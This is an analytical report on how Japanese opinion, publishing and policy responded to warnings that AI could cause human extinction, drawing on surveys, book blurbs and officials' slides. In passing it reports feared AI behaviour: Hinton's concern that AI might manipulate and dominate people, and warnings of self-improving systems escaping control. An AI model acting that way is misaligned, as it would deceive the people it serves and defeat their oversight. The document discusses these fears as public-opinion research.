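By December, AI不安 (AI anxiety) was familiar enough for the Japanese book site Nikkei BOOK Plus to use in a headline. The site's editors introduced Kyohei Mizutani's list of recommended books by saying that people were coming across the phrase more often, and they linked it to the fear that AI's progress threatens human survival. This one article shows that the editors expected readers to understand the phrase in this sense, but not how common the phrase was or that everyone who used it was thinking of extinction.

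Worry about AI in Japan also had other causes. Jeong Mok-hee (2026) described unease in Japan in *AI가 인류 파멸시킬 수도* ("AI could destroy humanity"), published in a South Korean newspaper on 17 September. The headline refers first to the destruction of humanity and then to someone in Japan who had used AI to write 100 novels and flooded a competition with them. The experts cited in the article wanted laws that would protect creators while encouraging AI, and such laws would do nothing about superintelligence.

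Mizutani, the former Google consultant who could not refute the Hayakawa translation, had not thought much about extinction before reading it. He wrote in Nikkei BOOK Plus that talk of AI destroying humanity had sounded to him like a conspiracy theory. After finishing the book, he began to read more about what was happening and what anyone could do. In late October he posted his thoughts on X under a title that means roughly "I'm tired of thinking about the future of AI, so I've just written down everything I'm thinking now". He wrote the post mainly for the people closest to him, especially his wife. By early December it had drawn more than 2.1 million impressions.

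Mizutani concluded that far more people were anxious than he had imagined. He thought a run of cyberattacks might have prepared them to see AI as more frightening and serious than they had supposed. The figure alone can't confirm this, but it is plausible, and it would explain why a long personal post in October spread so widely when the book had been in Japanese shops for months.

X counts an impression each time a post appears on a screen, including when someone scrolls past without reading it, so one person can produce several. Even if every impression had come from a different resident of Japan, the post would have reached less than 2% of the population. The total also includes impressions from people who thought Mizutani was wrong, and from some who may have liked the title because they too were tired of thinking about AI. The count is good evidence that the post spread well beyond his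 own circle, but it reveals little about what anyone believed afterwards.

Mizutani says some younger readers replied that the post had made them anxious about the future, and that he felt bad about it. In those cases the post had helped to create a fear, or at least shape it, rather than revealing one that already existed. This was partly why he compiled the list of books, which he hoped would neither stir people up nor make them complacent. Researchers could learn more from sorting a sample of the replies and quoted reposts by topic, such as extinction, jobs or cyberattacks, than from the total.

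It is harder to tell whether any of this worry turned into campaigning. Coxon had proposed a temporary ban, which campaigners could have taken up as a demand. Akahata, TV Asahi, yomoyomo and Mizutani do not mention a Japanese protest, petition or campaign group on the subject, but they were not looking for one and could easily have missed a small demonstration in Tokyo. The nearest thing to an organised response is the work of Yamakawa and the AI Alignment Network, but that is a researchers' project, and the symbiosis manifesto is about preparing for superintelligence, not preventing it. Searching Japanese petition sites and demonstration notices since September would be a sensible place to start.

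## How worried is the Japanese public?

Opinion surveys are a better guide to public worry than view counts on X. They suggest that people in Japan are lukewarm about AI rather than frightened of it. In a large survey of 30 countries in spring 2025, people in Japan were the least likely to feel nervous about AI products, though their nervousness had grown a little each year. But all these surveys covered AI in general, or harms such as lost jobs and false information. No survey was found that asked people in Japan about human extinction, loss of control or superintelligence, though one may exist.

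### Two Japanese studies from late 2023

The University of Tokyo runs a panel of younger adults chosen at random from residents' registers. Most polls about AI instead rely on people who signed up to answer questionnaires online, who may be unusually comfortable with technology. Between 3 and 29 October 2023, four to five months after the extinction statement, 1,528 panel members aged 20 to 42 answered a web questionnaire that included questions about generative AI. The response rate was about 74%.

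In a survey reported in *What Determines Acceptance of the Generative AI Age?* (Kanoh, 2026), respondents rated how much they welcomed the spread of generative AI, from 1 (do not welcome) to 10 (welcome). The average was 5.53, almost exactly the neutral midpoint of 5.5. Men averaged 6.13 and women 5.14, while people above and below the age of 34 hardly differed. Only 21.7% of respondents had used generative AI.

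A low score on this scale doesn't necessarily mean fear. An illustrator angry about copyright and a shop assistant with no use for a chatbot might both choose 3. The written comments reveal more because respondents could raise whatever they liked. Kanoh analysed which words tended to occur together in the comments and found practical themes. People mentioned efficiency and help with learning, and they wanted privacy protection, clear copyright rules and measures against misuse. Human survival was not among the themes. None of the other surveys comes as close to showing what Japanese people thought of without prompting, but the method picks out common topics and would have missed a few comments about extinction.

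For the second study, part of a project called "The Dark Side of AI", researchers questioned 1,377 members of the public online in December 2023. A year later they questioned another 1,200, along with 500 professionals. *Public perceptions of AI's risks and benefits*, a conference paper from the project, summarises the main findings of the 2023 survey, which took place a year after ChatGPT came out. Only 10 to 20% of respondents were aware of using various AI devices and services. When shown seven terms, including "generative AI" and "deep learning", 75% said they didn't know what any of them meant.

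In the survey, people who knew more about AI expected more benefits from it, but they were neither more nor less concerned about its risks. This result gives no support to officials who hope that education will calm people down, or to campaigners who think that people will become alarmed once they understand the technology. The summary does not list the risks, so the finding can't be extended to extinction. The average respondent in 2023 also knew too little about AI for the survey to show how experts' attitudes differ.

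### Awareness and mixed feelings

The Pew Research Center (2025), an American polling organisation, asked people in 25 countries whether they had heard or read a lot, a little or nothing at all about AI, which it described as technology "designed to learn tasks that humans typically do". It interviewed people in Japan by telephone between January and April 2025. The news site Parameter reports that 53% of Japanese respondents had heard or read a lot, just ahead of France on 52% and Germany on 51%. The median across the countries was 34%.

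Parameter presented this as Japan leading the world in in-depth knowledge of AI, which goes too far, because people can hear a lot about AI without being able to explain it. In another survey that spring, only 41% of people in Japan said they had a good understanding of what AI is, the lowest share in 30 countries. The Pew Research Center found that awareness rises with national income, and that only 14% of people in India and 12% in Kenya had heard a lot about AI. Japan's figure therefore shows that AI news reaches people in a rich country with a large press, not how worried they are.

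Pew's other question came closer to measuring worry. It asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life made people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In Japan 55% chose "equally" and 28% were more concerned, which leaves at most 17% who were more excited. In the United States 38% chose "equally" and 50% were more concerned, while in South Korea only 16% were more concerned. No more than three in ten people in any country were more excited than concerned.

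More than half of the Japanese sample chose "equally", the middle answer to Pew's question. That answer doesn't distinguish people who find AI both thrilling and terrifying from people who feel little about it either way.

### Low excitement and low fear

The market research company Ipsos (2025) surveyed 23,216 adults in 30 countries, nearly all of them online, between 21 March and 4 April 2025. About 2,000 were in Japan, aged 16 to 74, and Ipsos weighted their answers to match the population. Respondents were asked separately whether they agreed that "products and services using artificial intelligence make me nervous" and whether the same products and services made them excited. The table gives the share who agreed with these and two other statements.

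| Country | Excited | Nervous | More benefits than drawbacks | Trust own government to regulate AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 46% | 29% | 48% | 32% |
| South Korea | 69% | 40% | 67% | 46% |
| Indonesia | 80% | 43% | 85% | 76% |
| Germany | 45% | 46% | 49% | 49% |
| France | 40% | 50% | 41% | 42% |
| Great Britain | 37% | 61% | 43% | 39% |
| United States | 38% | 64% | 42% | 31% |
| 30-country average | 52% | 53% | 56% | 54% |

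Of the 30 countries surveyed, Japan was the least nervous, by 11 points, and somewhat less excited than average. Ipsos called it "a bit of an outlier: neither excited nor nervous".

Between 25% and 54% of the Japanese sample agreed with neither statement. Since 46% were excited and 29% were nervous, 25% were neither if nobody was both, and 54% were neither if everyone who was nervous was also excited. In the United States the two figures add up to 102%, so at least 2% of the sample must have been both excited and nervous, and anywhere from zero to 36% could have been neither.

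Part of the Japanese pattern may come from reluctance to give a definite answer. About 17% of people in Japan neither agreed nor disagreed that AI products made them nervous, compared with 8% of Americans. But 54% of the Japanese sample disagreed, almost twice the American share, so reluctance explains only some of the gap.

### Pessimistic in one report, hopeful in the next

These figures are hard to reconcile with the common description of Japanese opinion as pessimistic. *AI Pessimism in Japan*, a March 2026 article from the Tokyo-based Sasakawa Peace Foundation, calls the country's views "strikingly pessimistic". Three months later, Ipsos's Japanese release of its 2026 results reported more excitement than anxiety, by 47% to 31%, according to PR Times' *45% of Japanese Respondents Say AI Has Significantly Changed Their Daily Lives* (2026). A reader who saw both might conclude that Japanese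 opinion had become more optimistic.

It had not. The foundation took its figures from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2025* (2025), a yearly collection of AI data from a Stanford University institute. For its international comparison, Stanford reprints Ipsos's results about a year late. The 2025 edition compares Ipsos's surveys of 2022 and 2024, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) has the survey of spring 2025. The "pessimistic" answers therefore date from 2024. Ipsos's own tables, with the 2026 release added, give this series for Japan:

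| Share of people in Japan who agreed | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI products make me excited | 51% | 47% | 46% | 47% |
| AI products make me nervous | 23% | 25% | 29% | 31% |
| AI products have more benefits than drawbacks | 52% | 48% | 48% | 50% |

Exactly the same share of people were excited in the "pessimistic" year of 2024 as in the hopeful one of 2026.

The change in answers doesn't seem to come from a change in wording. The Japanese summary for 2024 used ワクワク, an informal word for looking forward to something, and 不安を感じる, to feel anxious or uneasy (Ipsos, 2024), and the 2026 release uses the same terms. One English account translates 不安 as "nervous" and another as "anxious", but it is the same word, also used in AI不安 (AI anxiety). The Japanese sample grew from about 1,000 people in 2024 to about 2,000 in 2025, which makes the result more precise but gives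 no reason to expect more cheerful answers.

The one real change was a rise in nervousness, contrary to the headline. Nervousness rose every year and was eight points higher in 2026 than in 2023. Ipsos considers a poll of 1,000 people accurate to within 3.5 percentage points, so a movement of one or two points from year to year means little, but an eight-point rise is unlikely to be chance. Excitement exceeded nervousness in every one of those years, but the lead that the 2026 release presented as good news was 16 points, down from 28 in 2023.

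The pessimism came mostly from other questions. Ipsos also asked whether AI would make various things better, worse or no different over the next three to five years. In 2024 only 17% of workers in Japan expected it to improve their own job, while 18% of respondents expected it to improve the job market and 19% expected it to improve their health. The foundation compared figures like these with much higher ones elsewhere in Asia and reasonably concluded that Japan was unenthusiastic.

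Japanese people who don't expect AI to improve jobs or health are more likely to expect no change than harm. In 2025, 20% of people in both Japan and the United States thought AI would make the job market better. In the United States 43% thought the job market would get worse and 25% expected no change, while in Japan 24% thought it would get worse and 39% expected no change. On health, 18% of people in Japan expected improvement, 9% expected deterioration and 58% expected no change.

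### Three explanations and the evidence for them

The Sasakawa Peace Foundation article suggests three possible causes: a bleak economic outlook, low trust in the authorities, and low use of AI combined with concerns about it. Each has to explain why the Japanese public expects little from AI but is also less nervous about it than other publics.

#### The economy

People who feel insecure may see automation as a threat before they see it as an opportunity. The article cites a study of Sweden and Japan in which people who worried about AI replacing them had more negative views of the technology. It also cites research showing that younger workers and those on non-standard contracts fear losing their jobs to AI more than others do. As early as 2018, 89% of people in Japan thought robots and computers would probably or definitely take over much of the work people do, according to a ten-country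 Pew survey reported by The Japan Times. Most expected greater inequality (83%) and difficulty finding new jobs (74%), but 74% also thought the economy would become more efficient, by far the highest share of any country surveyed.

South Korea is evidence against this explanation. In the 2025 Ipsos survey, 53% of South Koreans expected AI to make the job market worse, the highest share among the 30 countries, and only 14% expected AI to improve it, the lowest share. South Koreans were still among the most excited about AI products, at 69%.

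Ipsos finds that the countries most excited about AI tend to be those where people think it will help the economy. Japan fits this pattern, as only 21% thought so, one of the lowest shares in the survey. But that question already asks for an opinion of AI, and people who expect AI to do good are likely to be excited about it, so the link doesn't show that general gloom about wages or prices makes people doubt the technology. To test that, researchers would need to ask the same people about the economy without mentioning AI.

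#### Trust

The foundation argues that people who distrust institutions come to distrust the technologies those institutions promote. It cites Japan's My Number card, an identity card that the government pushed hard and many people resisted. Only 32% of people in Japan told Ipsos that they trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, compared with an average of 54%.

The United States and Hungary had almost the same level of trust as Japan, at 31% and 33%. But 64% of Americans and 55% of Hungarians were nervous about AI, compared with 29% of people in Japan. Ipsos suggested that low trust could explain American nervousness, but the Japanese result shows that low trust alone isn't enough to make people nervous.

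Distrust might still reduce enthusiasm. Levels of excitement in the three countries were closer together, at 46% in Japan, 44% in Hungary and 38% in the United States, all below average. If so, people who don't trust the authorities expect little good from AI, but something else determines whether they fear it.

#### Low use

This explanation has the best support. The foundation cites an OECD finding that about 19% of employees in Japan used AI at work, against 30 to 55% in comparable countries. Many people who did not use generative AI said they didn't need it or didn't know how to use it. In the University of Tokyo panel, past use of generative AI was the strongest predictor of welcoming its spread, even after Kanoh allowed for other differences between respondents.

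People may have warmed to AI after trying it, or tried it because they already liked the idea, and the foundation acknowledges that the influence could run both ways. According to government figures that Kanoh quotes, the share of people in Japan who had used generative AI rose from 9.1% in the survey for the 2023 fiscal year to 26.7% in the next. If using AI made people enthusiastic, excitement should have risen too, but in the Ipsos surveys it stayed at 46 or 47% from 2024 to 2026, while nervousness rose. It is still possible that new users became more excited while everyone else became less so.

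Companies' experience suggests another reason for doubt. In a six-country survey by the consulting group PwC, only 9% of firms in Japan said generative AI had exceeded their expectations, the lowest share of the six, according to Japan Today's *Japan ranks lowest among 6 nations in survey on expectations*. Managers don't represent the general public, but their answers show that people can use AI and remain unimpressed.

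"Dark Side of AI" found that people who knew more about AI had higher expectations of it but were no less concerned, so people who learn more could become more hopeful and stay just as worried. The foundation considers familiarity the most practical of the three causes to address in the short term, and a government with targets for AI use might agree. But concern about privacy, copyright or faked images would probably remain until someone dealt with those problems.

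None of the three surveys explains why the Japanese are so much less nervous than the Americans. A popular hypothesis is that the Japanese are fond of the friendly robots in their fiction, but none of the surveys tested whether people's answers were related to the stories they grew up on. Even if that fondness exists, large majorities in the 2018 survey still expected robots to cause unemployment and inequality.

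### Nervousness and belief in extinction

None of these figures shows how many people believe AI might cause human extinction. Ipsos asked about products and services that use AI, which to most people means chatbots, translation apps and recommendations in online shops. Ipsos would count a programmer who happily uses an AI assistant all day as not nervous, even if the programmer thinks a future superintelligence will probably kill everyone. A pensioner who finds talk of extinction ridiculous would still count as nervous if they worried about criminals using AI to imitate a grandchild's voice.

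Support for regulation also doesn't show whether people fear extinction. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation cites a Kyodo poll from April 2023, a month after the pause letter and a month before the extinction statement, in which nearly 70% of people in Japan wanted AI development to be regulated. They could have wanted regulation to prevent extinction, but equally to protect privacy or jobs, or to stop chatbots from giving false answers.

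American pollsters asked more directly after the September 2026 alarm. On 30 September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% of Americans were concerned about a potential threat from AI to human survival. A CNN poll of 1,206 adults on 16 and 17 September asked about superintelligence but not extinction. It found that 88% were concerned about the possibility that AI will one day surpass human intelligence and 12% were excited, according to Kim Hyo-jin's *미국인 10명 중 9명 "AI, 기대보다 우려"* (2026), an article for a South Korean news site.

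These figures can't tell us how many people in Japan fear for human survival. In 2025 nervousness in Japan was a little under half the American level, and applying that ratio to the 73% would give about a third. But this assumes that nervousness about products and concern about extinction rise and fall together, and in the same proportion in both countries, which nobody has shown. It also combines a survey from spring 2025 with one that Quinnipiac published three weeks after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic.

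Only two Japanese polls published after that resignation have come to light, and neither was about extinction. The Egyptian newspaper Al-Shorouk reported on 29 September that 70% of respondents to a Japanese government survey viewed the use of AI in health care favourably. *91 Prozent der Menschen in Japan fürchten Manipulation durch KI‑generierte Falschinformationen* (Ziegler, 2026), published on 15 October on a German site about Japan, reported a Yomiuri poll in which 91% feared manipulation by false information made with AI. Pollsters often publish results weeks after the interviews, so these polls may not reflect reactions to September's events.

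The Yomiuri figure is far higher than the one Ipsos found in 2025, when only 34% of people in Japan said AI would worsen the amount of disinformation on the internet. People may have become more worried in the eighteen months between the two polls, but the questions also differed. Ipsos asked for a forecast and let people answer that things would stay the same or get better. Yomiuri asked about fear of a particular harm, and few people will say that being manipulated doesn't bother them.

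If a Japanese newspaper asked readers whether they were concerned that AI might threaten human survival, a large majority might well say yes, as they did in America. The editors could then print an alarming headline, though many of those people might think the chance was one in a million. In the American poll, people were much more worried about humans using AI to harm others than about AI threatening humanity, according to Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac.

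A better survey would ask people how likely they think it is that AI will cause human extinction within a stated period, and would let them answer that they have never thought about it. That answer could be the most common in Japan, since few people there knew what "generative AI" meant in 2023. Researchers should also use the word 絶滅 (extinction) for half the sample and 滅亡 (downfall) for the other half, to see how much the looser word changes the result. A follow-up could ask whether people blame the machine or whoever is using it. Ipsos already surveys people in Japan about AI every year, so it could add the first question at little cost and compare the answers with those from some thirty other countries.

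## Did the warnings revive or displace the idea of a 2045 singularity?

The available evidence suggests that the idea of a 2045 singularity and the warnings of extinction carried on separately, for different readers. Publishers still put 2045 on the covers of books about work and the future, while people who write about extinction mostly ignore the year. If the warnings had revived the 2045 idea, Japanese texts about extinction should mention 2045 and the singularity. If they had displaced it, those texts should use the words superintelligence, AGI and extinction, with a nearer date or none, and 2045 should have disappeared from new books. The words and dates that writers choose are a better clue than surveys about AI products, which can't show what people imagine when they hear that machines might end humanity.

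This conclusion is tentative because it rests on library records of ten books published between May 2024 and July 2026, a few older books, and a handful of articles, slides and speeches. The ten came from catalogue searches, so they don't indicate how many such titles appeared each year. Monthly search figures and newspaper counts would be stronger evidence, but none has been found for the years since 2023. Both would be hard to interpret. Newspapers also have reason to mention 2045 as the centenary of the end of the Second World War. If Japanese searches for シンギュラリティ (singularity) rose in September 2026, the rise might have begun in July.

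On 25 July Sam Altman of OpenAI said on a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity", and that he had been waiting for this his whole life, according to the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026). Fortune (2026) wrote that comments by Altman and Elon Musk had brought new attention to a term once associated mostly with science fiction. Experts at the university disagreed with Altman, arguing that AI could not yet learn as it went along or make itself smarter. Whether AI could make itself smarter depends on what counts, since it was by then helping its developers build the next systems. Altman revived the term with delight, not as a warning, and he did not mention 2045, a date that would no longer apply if the singularity had already started.

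### What publishers put on the cover

Two of the ten books have 2045 in the title. Nikkei BP published Tomomura's *2045：不都合な未来予測48* ("2045: 48 inconvenient forecasts") in November 2024. It opens with the years 2025 to 2030, and its first forecast is that pay rates for white-collar work will plunge. It then turns to models, celebrities and voice actors, and the fourth forecast is that countries' guidelines on using generative AI will soon become ineffective. Shinichiro Yasukawa's *未来思考2045* ("Foresight 2045") was published in April 2026 with a subtitle about crisis, division and how AI will change the world. The publisher promoted it by asking how people such as Steve Jobs, the science fiction writer Sakyo Komatsu and the SoftBank founder Masayoshi Son thought about the future.

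Neither publisher mentions extinction in the title or the blurb, and 2045 may not even refer to the singularity in either case. In Takuya Matsuda's *2045年問題* (2013), it was the year in which computers would overtake people. But for someone writing in the mid-2020s, 2045 is about twenty years away, a convenient distance for a book of forecasts, so its use in a title can now mean little more than "the next twenty years".

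The word "singularity" is also less closely tied to the date. In 2018, a heading in Kozaki's popular guide said the singularity would arrive in 2045. Three of the recent publishers use the word in their blurbs without that year. Yoshihiro Taguchi's *知能とはなにか* ("What is intelligence?", January 2025) examines whether the singularity hypothesis holds up. The publisher of Hiroshi Okamoto's *AI革命* ("The AI revolution", October 2025) asked whether reaching the singularity would bring happiness or 破滅 (ruin). Of the ten, this comes closest to a revival because it links the singularity to a possible catastrophe. But Kozaki had asked almost the same question in 2018, so the warnings aren't needed to explain it.

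The third blurb is for Masahiro Miyazaki's *AI vs.人間の近未来* ("The near future of AI versus humans", 2024). The publisher told readers that people expect the singularity in 2025, which may be a misprint for 2045. It said the spread of generative AI and ChatGPT had made the forecast more believable. A year after the extinction statement, ChatGPT was doing more to promote the idea of the singularity than Geoffrey Hinton or the Center for AI Safety.

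The 2045 framing survives intact in at least one place. An undated Kyoto University page for a book by the philosopher Yasuo Deguchi includes the claim that the singularity will come in 2045 and the question of whether AI will dominate people or become their slave. Deguchi suggests that people and AI could become best friends, a view closer to Hiroshi Yamakawa's idea of symbiosis than to calls for a halt.

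Other titles use the newer vocabulary. Kaoru Takeuchi's *スーパーAIが人間を超える日* ("The day super-AI surpasses humans", April 2025) uses the same phrase, を超える日, as Matsuda's 2013 subtitle, "the day computers surpass humankind". But Takeuchi's subtitle, about how to live in the age of AGI, refers to AGI where Matsuda's book gave a year. In July 2026 Yuma Matsuda, a different author, published *AI覇権戦争* ("The war for AI supremacy"), which its publisher said was about a fierce struggle between states and big companies over superintelligence.

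The translation of Yudkowsky and Soares appeared in April 2026, according to the National Diet Library's record. In the blurb, Hayakawa connected the danger to the large reasoning models now in development and called it very likely that an AI cleverer than people would kill everyone, but gave no year and didn't use the word "singularity". The following month Osamu Tekina published *AIは人間を殺さない、飼い殺す* (roughly, "AI won't kill humans, it will keep them in a cage"). The cage is a comfortable totalitarianism. His publisher nevertheless called the book a prophecy of humanity's 滅亡 (downfall), a word people use loosely enough to apply it to a future in which AI kills no one.

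None of the ten publishers put 2045 and extinction together on the cover or in the blurb. This is only modest evidence against a revival, because titles and blurbs are sales copy and the book itself may discuss 2045 at length. It also counts against displacement, since Yasukawa's book and the Hayakawa translation came out in the same month.

### Kurzweil's second book and his other date

The best opportunity for the warnings to revive the 2045 framing came in November 2024, when NHK Publishing released Noriaki Takahashi's translation of *The Singularity Is Nearer* by Ray Kurzweil, who had supplied the date. The translation is titled *シンギュラリティはより近く*, with the subtitle "when humanity merges with AI". The publisher told readers that people would soon exceed their biological limits and, with some exaggeration, that Kurzweil had been right about the future every time.

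In *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Kurzweil expects that around 2045 people will merge with superhuman AI by connecting their brains to layers of virtual neurons in the cloud. He also considers whether someone could transfer their memories and personality to a digital medium. One of the book's eight chapters covers dangers, but the Publishers Weekly reviewer called his forecast fanciful and thought he dealt with the harms mostly in passing. A Japanese reader frightened by the extinction statement would have found the same 2045 date in the book, and most of Kurzweil's earlier optimism.

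The translation did get attention. Yutaka Matsuo reviewed it for the Nikkei, according to *Book Review “Singularity is Closer” by Ray Kurzweil*, a notice from his laboratory at the University of Tokyo. Only months before the translation came out, he had told a roundtable that he preferred not to start with the singularity.

Kurzweil has always predicted that AI would reach human level around 2029 and that the merger would follow around 2045. Matsuda's 2014 conference paper reported the forecast that AI would become conscious around 2029. The next year, according to Dentsu-ho, he predicted AGI by 2029 at a sold-out event on the singularity. But the cover of his book carried the date 2045, which became a catchphrase in Japan.

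Jacob Coxon, the researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, warned of catastrophe by the end of the 2020s, which is when Kurzweil expects human-level AI. A reader who moved from Matsuda to Coxon could keep Kurzweil's timetable and would only have to decide that the danger starts then instead of at the singularity in 2045. Kurzweil thinks people will use the sixteen years between the two dates to improve themselves along with the machines, but Coxon expects self-improving AI to leave people behind before they can. Kurzweil hadn't changed either date by 24 September, when a Hungarian technology page, itmania.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint*, reported that he still expected people to become up to a million times more intelligent.

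### Masayoshi Son's forecasts

SoftBank's CEO, Masayoshi Son, is Japan's best-known forecaster of superintelligence and wants to build it. He once predicted that it would arrive in about 2047, according to Griffin (2023), in *Softbank CEO Son says AGI will arrive within the next ten years*. Griffin's page is a futurist's blog and not strong evidence, but the year is close enough to 2045 to be believable. By October 2023 Son expected superintelligence within a decade. Taylor (2023), in *Softbank’s CEO says you’ll end up like a mindless goldfish*, noted that this was the kind of AI that had prompted doomsday warnings from prominent people in technology. As the headline suggests, Son instead warned people about what would happen to them if they failed to embrace AI.

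Son gave more detail at SoftBank's shareholders' meeting in Tokyo on 21 June 2024. AI News (2024) reports that he expected AI to be one to ten times smarter than people by 2030 and 10,000 times smarter by 2035. He compared AGI to a human genius and said artificial superintelligence (ASI) would be far beyond that. There is no scale for measuring whether one mind is 10,000 times as intelligent as another, so the figure is best read as "incomparably smarter". Son also told shareholders that he had been born to bring ASI about and that all his earlier businesses had been practice, according to Asia Business Daily's *Son Jeong-ui*, which drew on the Sankei newspaper. SoftBank Group's *第44回定時株主総会* (2024), the company's document for the meeting, opens with the usual notice that its forecasts and beliefs are not guarantees.

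Fortune (2024) called ASI Son's new obsession and noted that it came after SoftBank had recovered from a bad spell and returned to "offense". His confidence has grown since. He wrote in his 2025 message to investors, SoftBank Group's *It all began with a photo*, that intelligence beyond the human kind was "on the verge of becoming reality". SoftBank Group's *Message from Chairman & CEO* now says the company aims to be the world's leading provider of platforms for ASI. Son adds there that ASI must work in harmony with human reason and morality, and that wisdom must guide it.

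He doesn't explain how anyone would make sure of that, which Yudkowsky and Soares see as the whole problem. But both sides expect machines far more intelligent than people to arrive soon and change everything. Akahata even reported Coxon's warning as being about 人工超知能 (ASI), the same term Son uses.

Son's forecasts also make it harder to argue that the warnings displaced the 2045 date. He shortened his timetable in the year after ChatGPT appeared, and he was not trying to frighten anyone. Shorter timetables seem to have come first from what the technology could do, which led both people who warned of extinction and people with shares to sell to adopt near dates.

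### Near dates without alarm

Officials in Tokyo also heard that AGI might arrive soon. Shota Imai, who earned his doctorate in Matsuo's laboratory and runs an AI company, gave a talk for a Finance Ministry seminar in 2025. His slides, *生成AIで世界はこう変わる* ("How generative AI will change the world"), listed forecasts for AGI. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said as early as 2026, Altman expected superintelligence in 2030 or 2031, and Hinton gave a range of five to twenty years. Only the far end of Hinton's range is close to 2045. Imai also cited Kurzweil, but for a prediction that by 2029 AI would pass the Turing test, which measures whether a machine can be mistaken for a person in conversation. Imai judged that AI had effectively done so by 2024.

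Imai advised listeners to assume that AI researchers correctly predict what will happen but expect it too late. If a researcher says ten years, they should think three. As an example, he cited three predictions for the next five years that he had given an education ministry panel in August 2024, two of which he considered more or less fulfilled within about a month. One was that AI would match people with doctorates at white-collar work.

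The rule has worked well recently, though Imai mostly chose cases that fit it. He allowed an exception for robots doing physical work. The 2025 date from Miyazaki's publisher is another exception, if it was not a misprint. The rule is still a striking claim to present to civil servants, because it moves every forecast date earlier. Applied to 2045, it would leave about six years from the date of the talk.

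Imai also quoted Hinton's fear that AI might one day try to manipulate and dominate people, but he did not suggest slowing down. He argued that cheap, open Chinese models had finally put Japan in a position to start competing, and he ended by discussing automation, leisure, competition and unemployment.

The economist Tomohiro Inoue made a similar argument to a panel of the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications in 2026. In his slides, *2050年の未来社会における仕事の在り方* ("Work in the society of 2050"), he recalled that his 2016 book had predicted general-purpose AI for around 2030, along with mass unemployment and the need for a basic income. So a near date was already circulating in Japan seven years before the extinction statement, as part of a prediction about jobs. Inoue then cited Amodei, who expected such AI within a few years, thought half of entry-level white-collar jobs might vanish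 within five, and said society was completely unprepared. Amodei had also signed the extinction statement, but Inoue drew on his forecast about employment.

### How the two framings differ

The 2045 framing as Matsuda popularised it contrasts most clearly with the warnings of September 2026. The 2023 extinction statement is too short for this comparison.

| | 2045 framing | Warnings of September 2026 |
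|---|---|---|
| Date | One fixed year, from a trend in computing power | The end of the 2020s, or within a decade |
| Cause of harm | Machines outdo people at work, or perhaps revolt | Companies build a self-improving system that nobody can control |
| Who is responsible | Nobody in particular | Named companies, by their own employees' account |
| What people can do | Retrain, compete, merge with machines | Regulate, slow down or temporarily ban development |

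Whether anyone can be held responsible matters at least as much as the date. NIFS's contents list for Matsuda's book puts a heading on *The Terminator* and the revolt of the computers next to one on the law of accelerating returns. Readers couldn't hold a fictional revolt or a curve on a graph to account, but Coxon accused OpenAI and Anthropic of gambling with people's lives, and companies can respond to an accusation. Three days after his post, Akahata reported calls in the US Congress to regulate the most advanced AI, and a proposal from OpenAI for enforceable safety rules in America. The article did not mention 2045 or the singularity.

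The 2045 idea and the extinction warnings were not entirely separate. Hatano's 2016 law school essay had already defined the 2045 problem as a loss of control, so the old label could cover an argument much like the new one. Kodansha's October 2026 promotion for a book on AGI warned of extinction, said humanity had ten decisive years, and announced that an "AGI era" would soon begin.

### Does a distant date invite people to wait?

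The 2045 date was plausibly easier to ignore than the warnings of extinction. An official or executive who was fifty in 2013 would have retired before 2045 and left the problem to a successor. A date based on a hardware trend also makes the singularity seem certain to arrive on schedule, whatever anyone does. When someone who builds the systems says that the danger is a few years off and that the builders are causing it, listeners have a reason to act now and someone to make demands of.

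The millennium bug, which gave the 2045 problem its name, complicates this. It also had a fixed date, and people did a great deal about it, but the deadline was close and programmers knew what caused the bug and how to fix it. A fixed date can spur people to act under those conditions. None of them held for superintelligence in 2013, and the case for waiting had some merit, since nobody knew what kind of system they would need to make safe.

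The 2045 framing encouraged delay on safety but not on industry, where Matsuda and Matsuo both wanted to move fast. Imai's slides suggest that an earlier date doesn't necessarily change this. He expected human-level AI within years and concluded that Japan should get moving.

None of these Japanese writers blames the year 2045 itself for delay. Yamakawa comes closest when he complains about flexible governance and distant dangers, while TV Asahi's bureau chief called for a slowdown without mentioning 2045. The link between a distant date and inaction is therefore an inference from how the two framings work, and a survey could easily prove it wrong.

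If 2030 arrives and people are still in charge, the public may stop listening to the warnings, even if the danger has only been delayed. Kurzweil has been able to repeat 2045 for two decades partly because nobody can yet show that he is wrong, but Coxon's nearer date can be checked much sooner.

A Japanese reader persuaded by Coxon would also find it hard to act on his warning, because the companies he accused are American. The obvious Japanese counterpart is SoftBank, which has invested in OpenAI and openly wants to lead the world in ASI. Akahata did not mention SoftBank, although a communist newspaper had no reason to protect the company's billionaire founder.

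## Did the warnings change Japan's policy of promoting AI?

The warnings did not change the Japanese government's aim of spreading AI quickly. But in November 2026, officials outlined the country's first binding duties for companies that provide the most capable AI, partly because such systems might behave in unexpected ways. Moves toward such duties began before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and company heads spoke up after him. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi had announced a review of the law on 10 July, two months before Coxon's post, and advisers to the ruling party had been discussing a law of this kind since early 2024.

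### A strategy older than the extinction statement

The ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) had a draft AI strategy by 30 March 2023, eight days after the date on the pause letter and two months before the extinction statement. In *AI ホワイトペーパー* (2023), the party's project team wrote that the kind of model behind ChatGPT could set off new economic growth. One expert the team consulted expected the technology to affect almost all white-collar work. Another compared the moment with the invention of the internal combustion engine, the semiconductor and the internet. In the sequel, *AI ホワイトペーパー 2024* (2024), subtitled "Towards the world's most AI-friendly country", the party called the 2023 paper the "Big Bang" of Japanese AI.

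Sam Altman met Prime Minister Fumio Kishida in Tokyo on 10 April 2023 and told reporters that OpenAI was considering an office in Japan. He signed the extinction statement seven weeks later. In between, Kishida's government created the AI Strategy Council, chaired by Yutaka Matsuo. The council published its first paper on 26 May, four days before the extinction statement came out, and sorted its concerns under seven headings: leaks of confidential and personal data, crime, disinformation, cyberattacks, AI in schools, copyright and unemployment. Its members could have taken up the earlier pause letter's question about losing control of civilisation, but their headings suggest that they had other worries.

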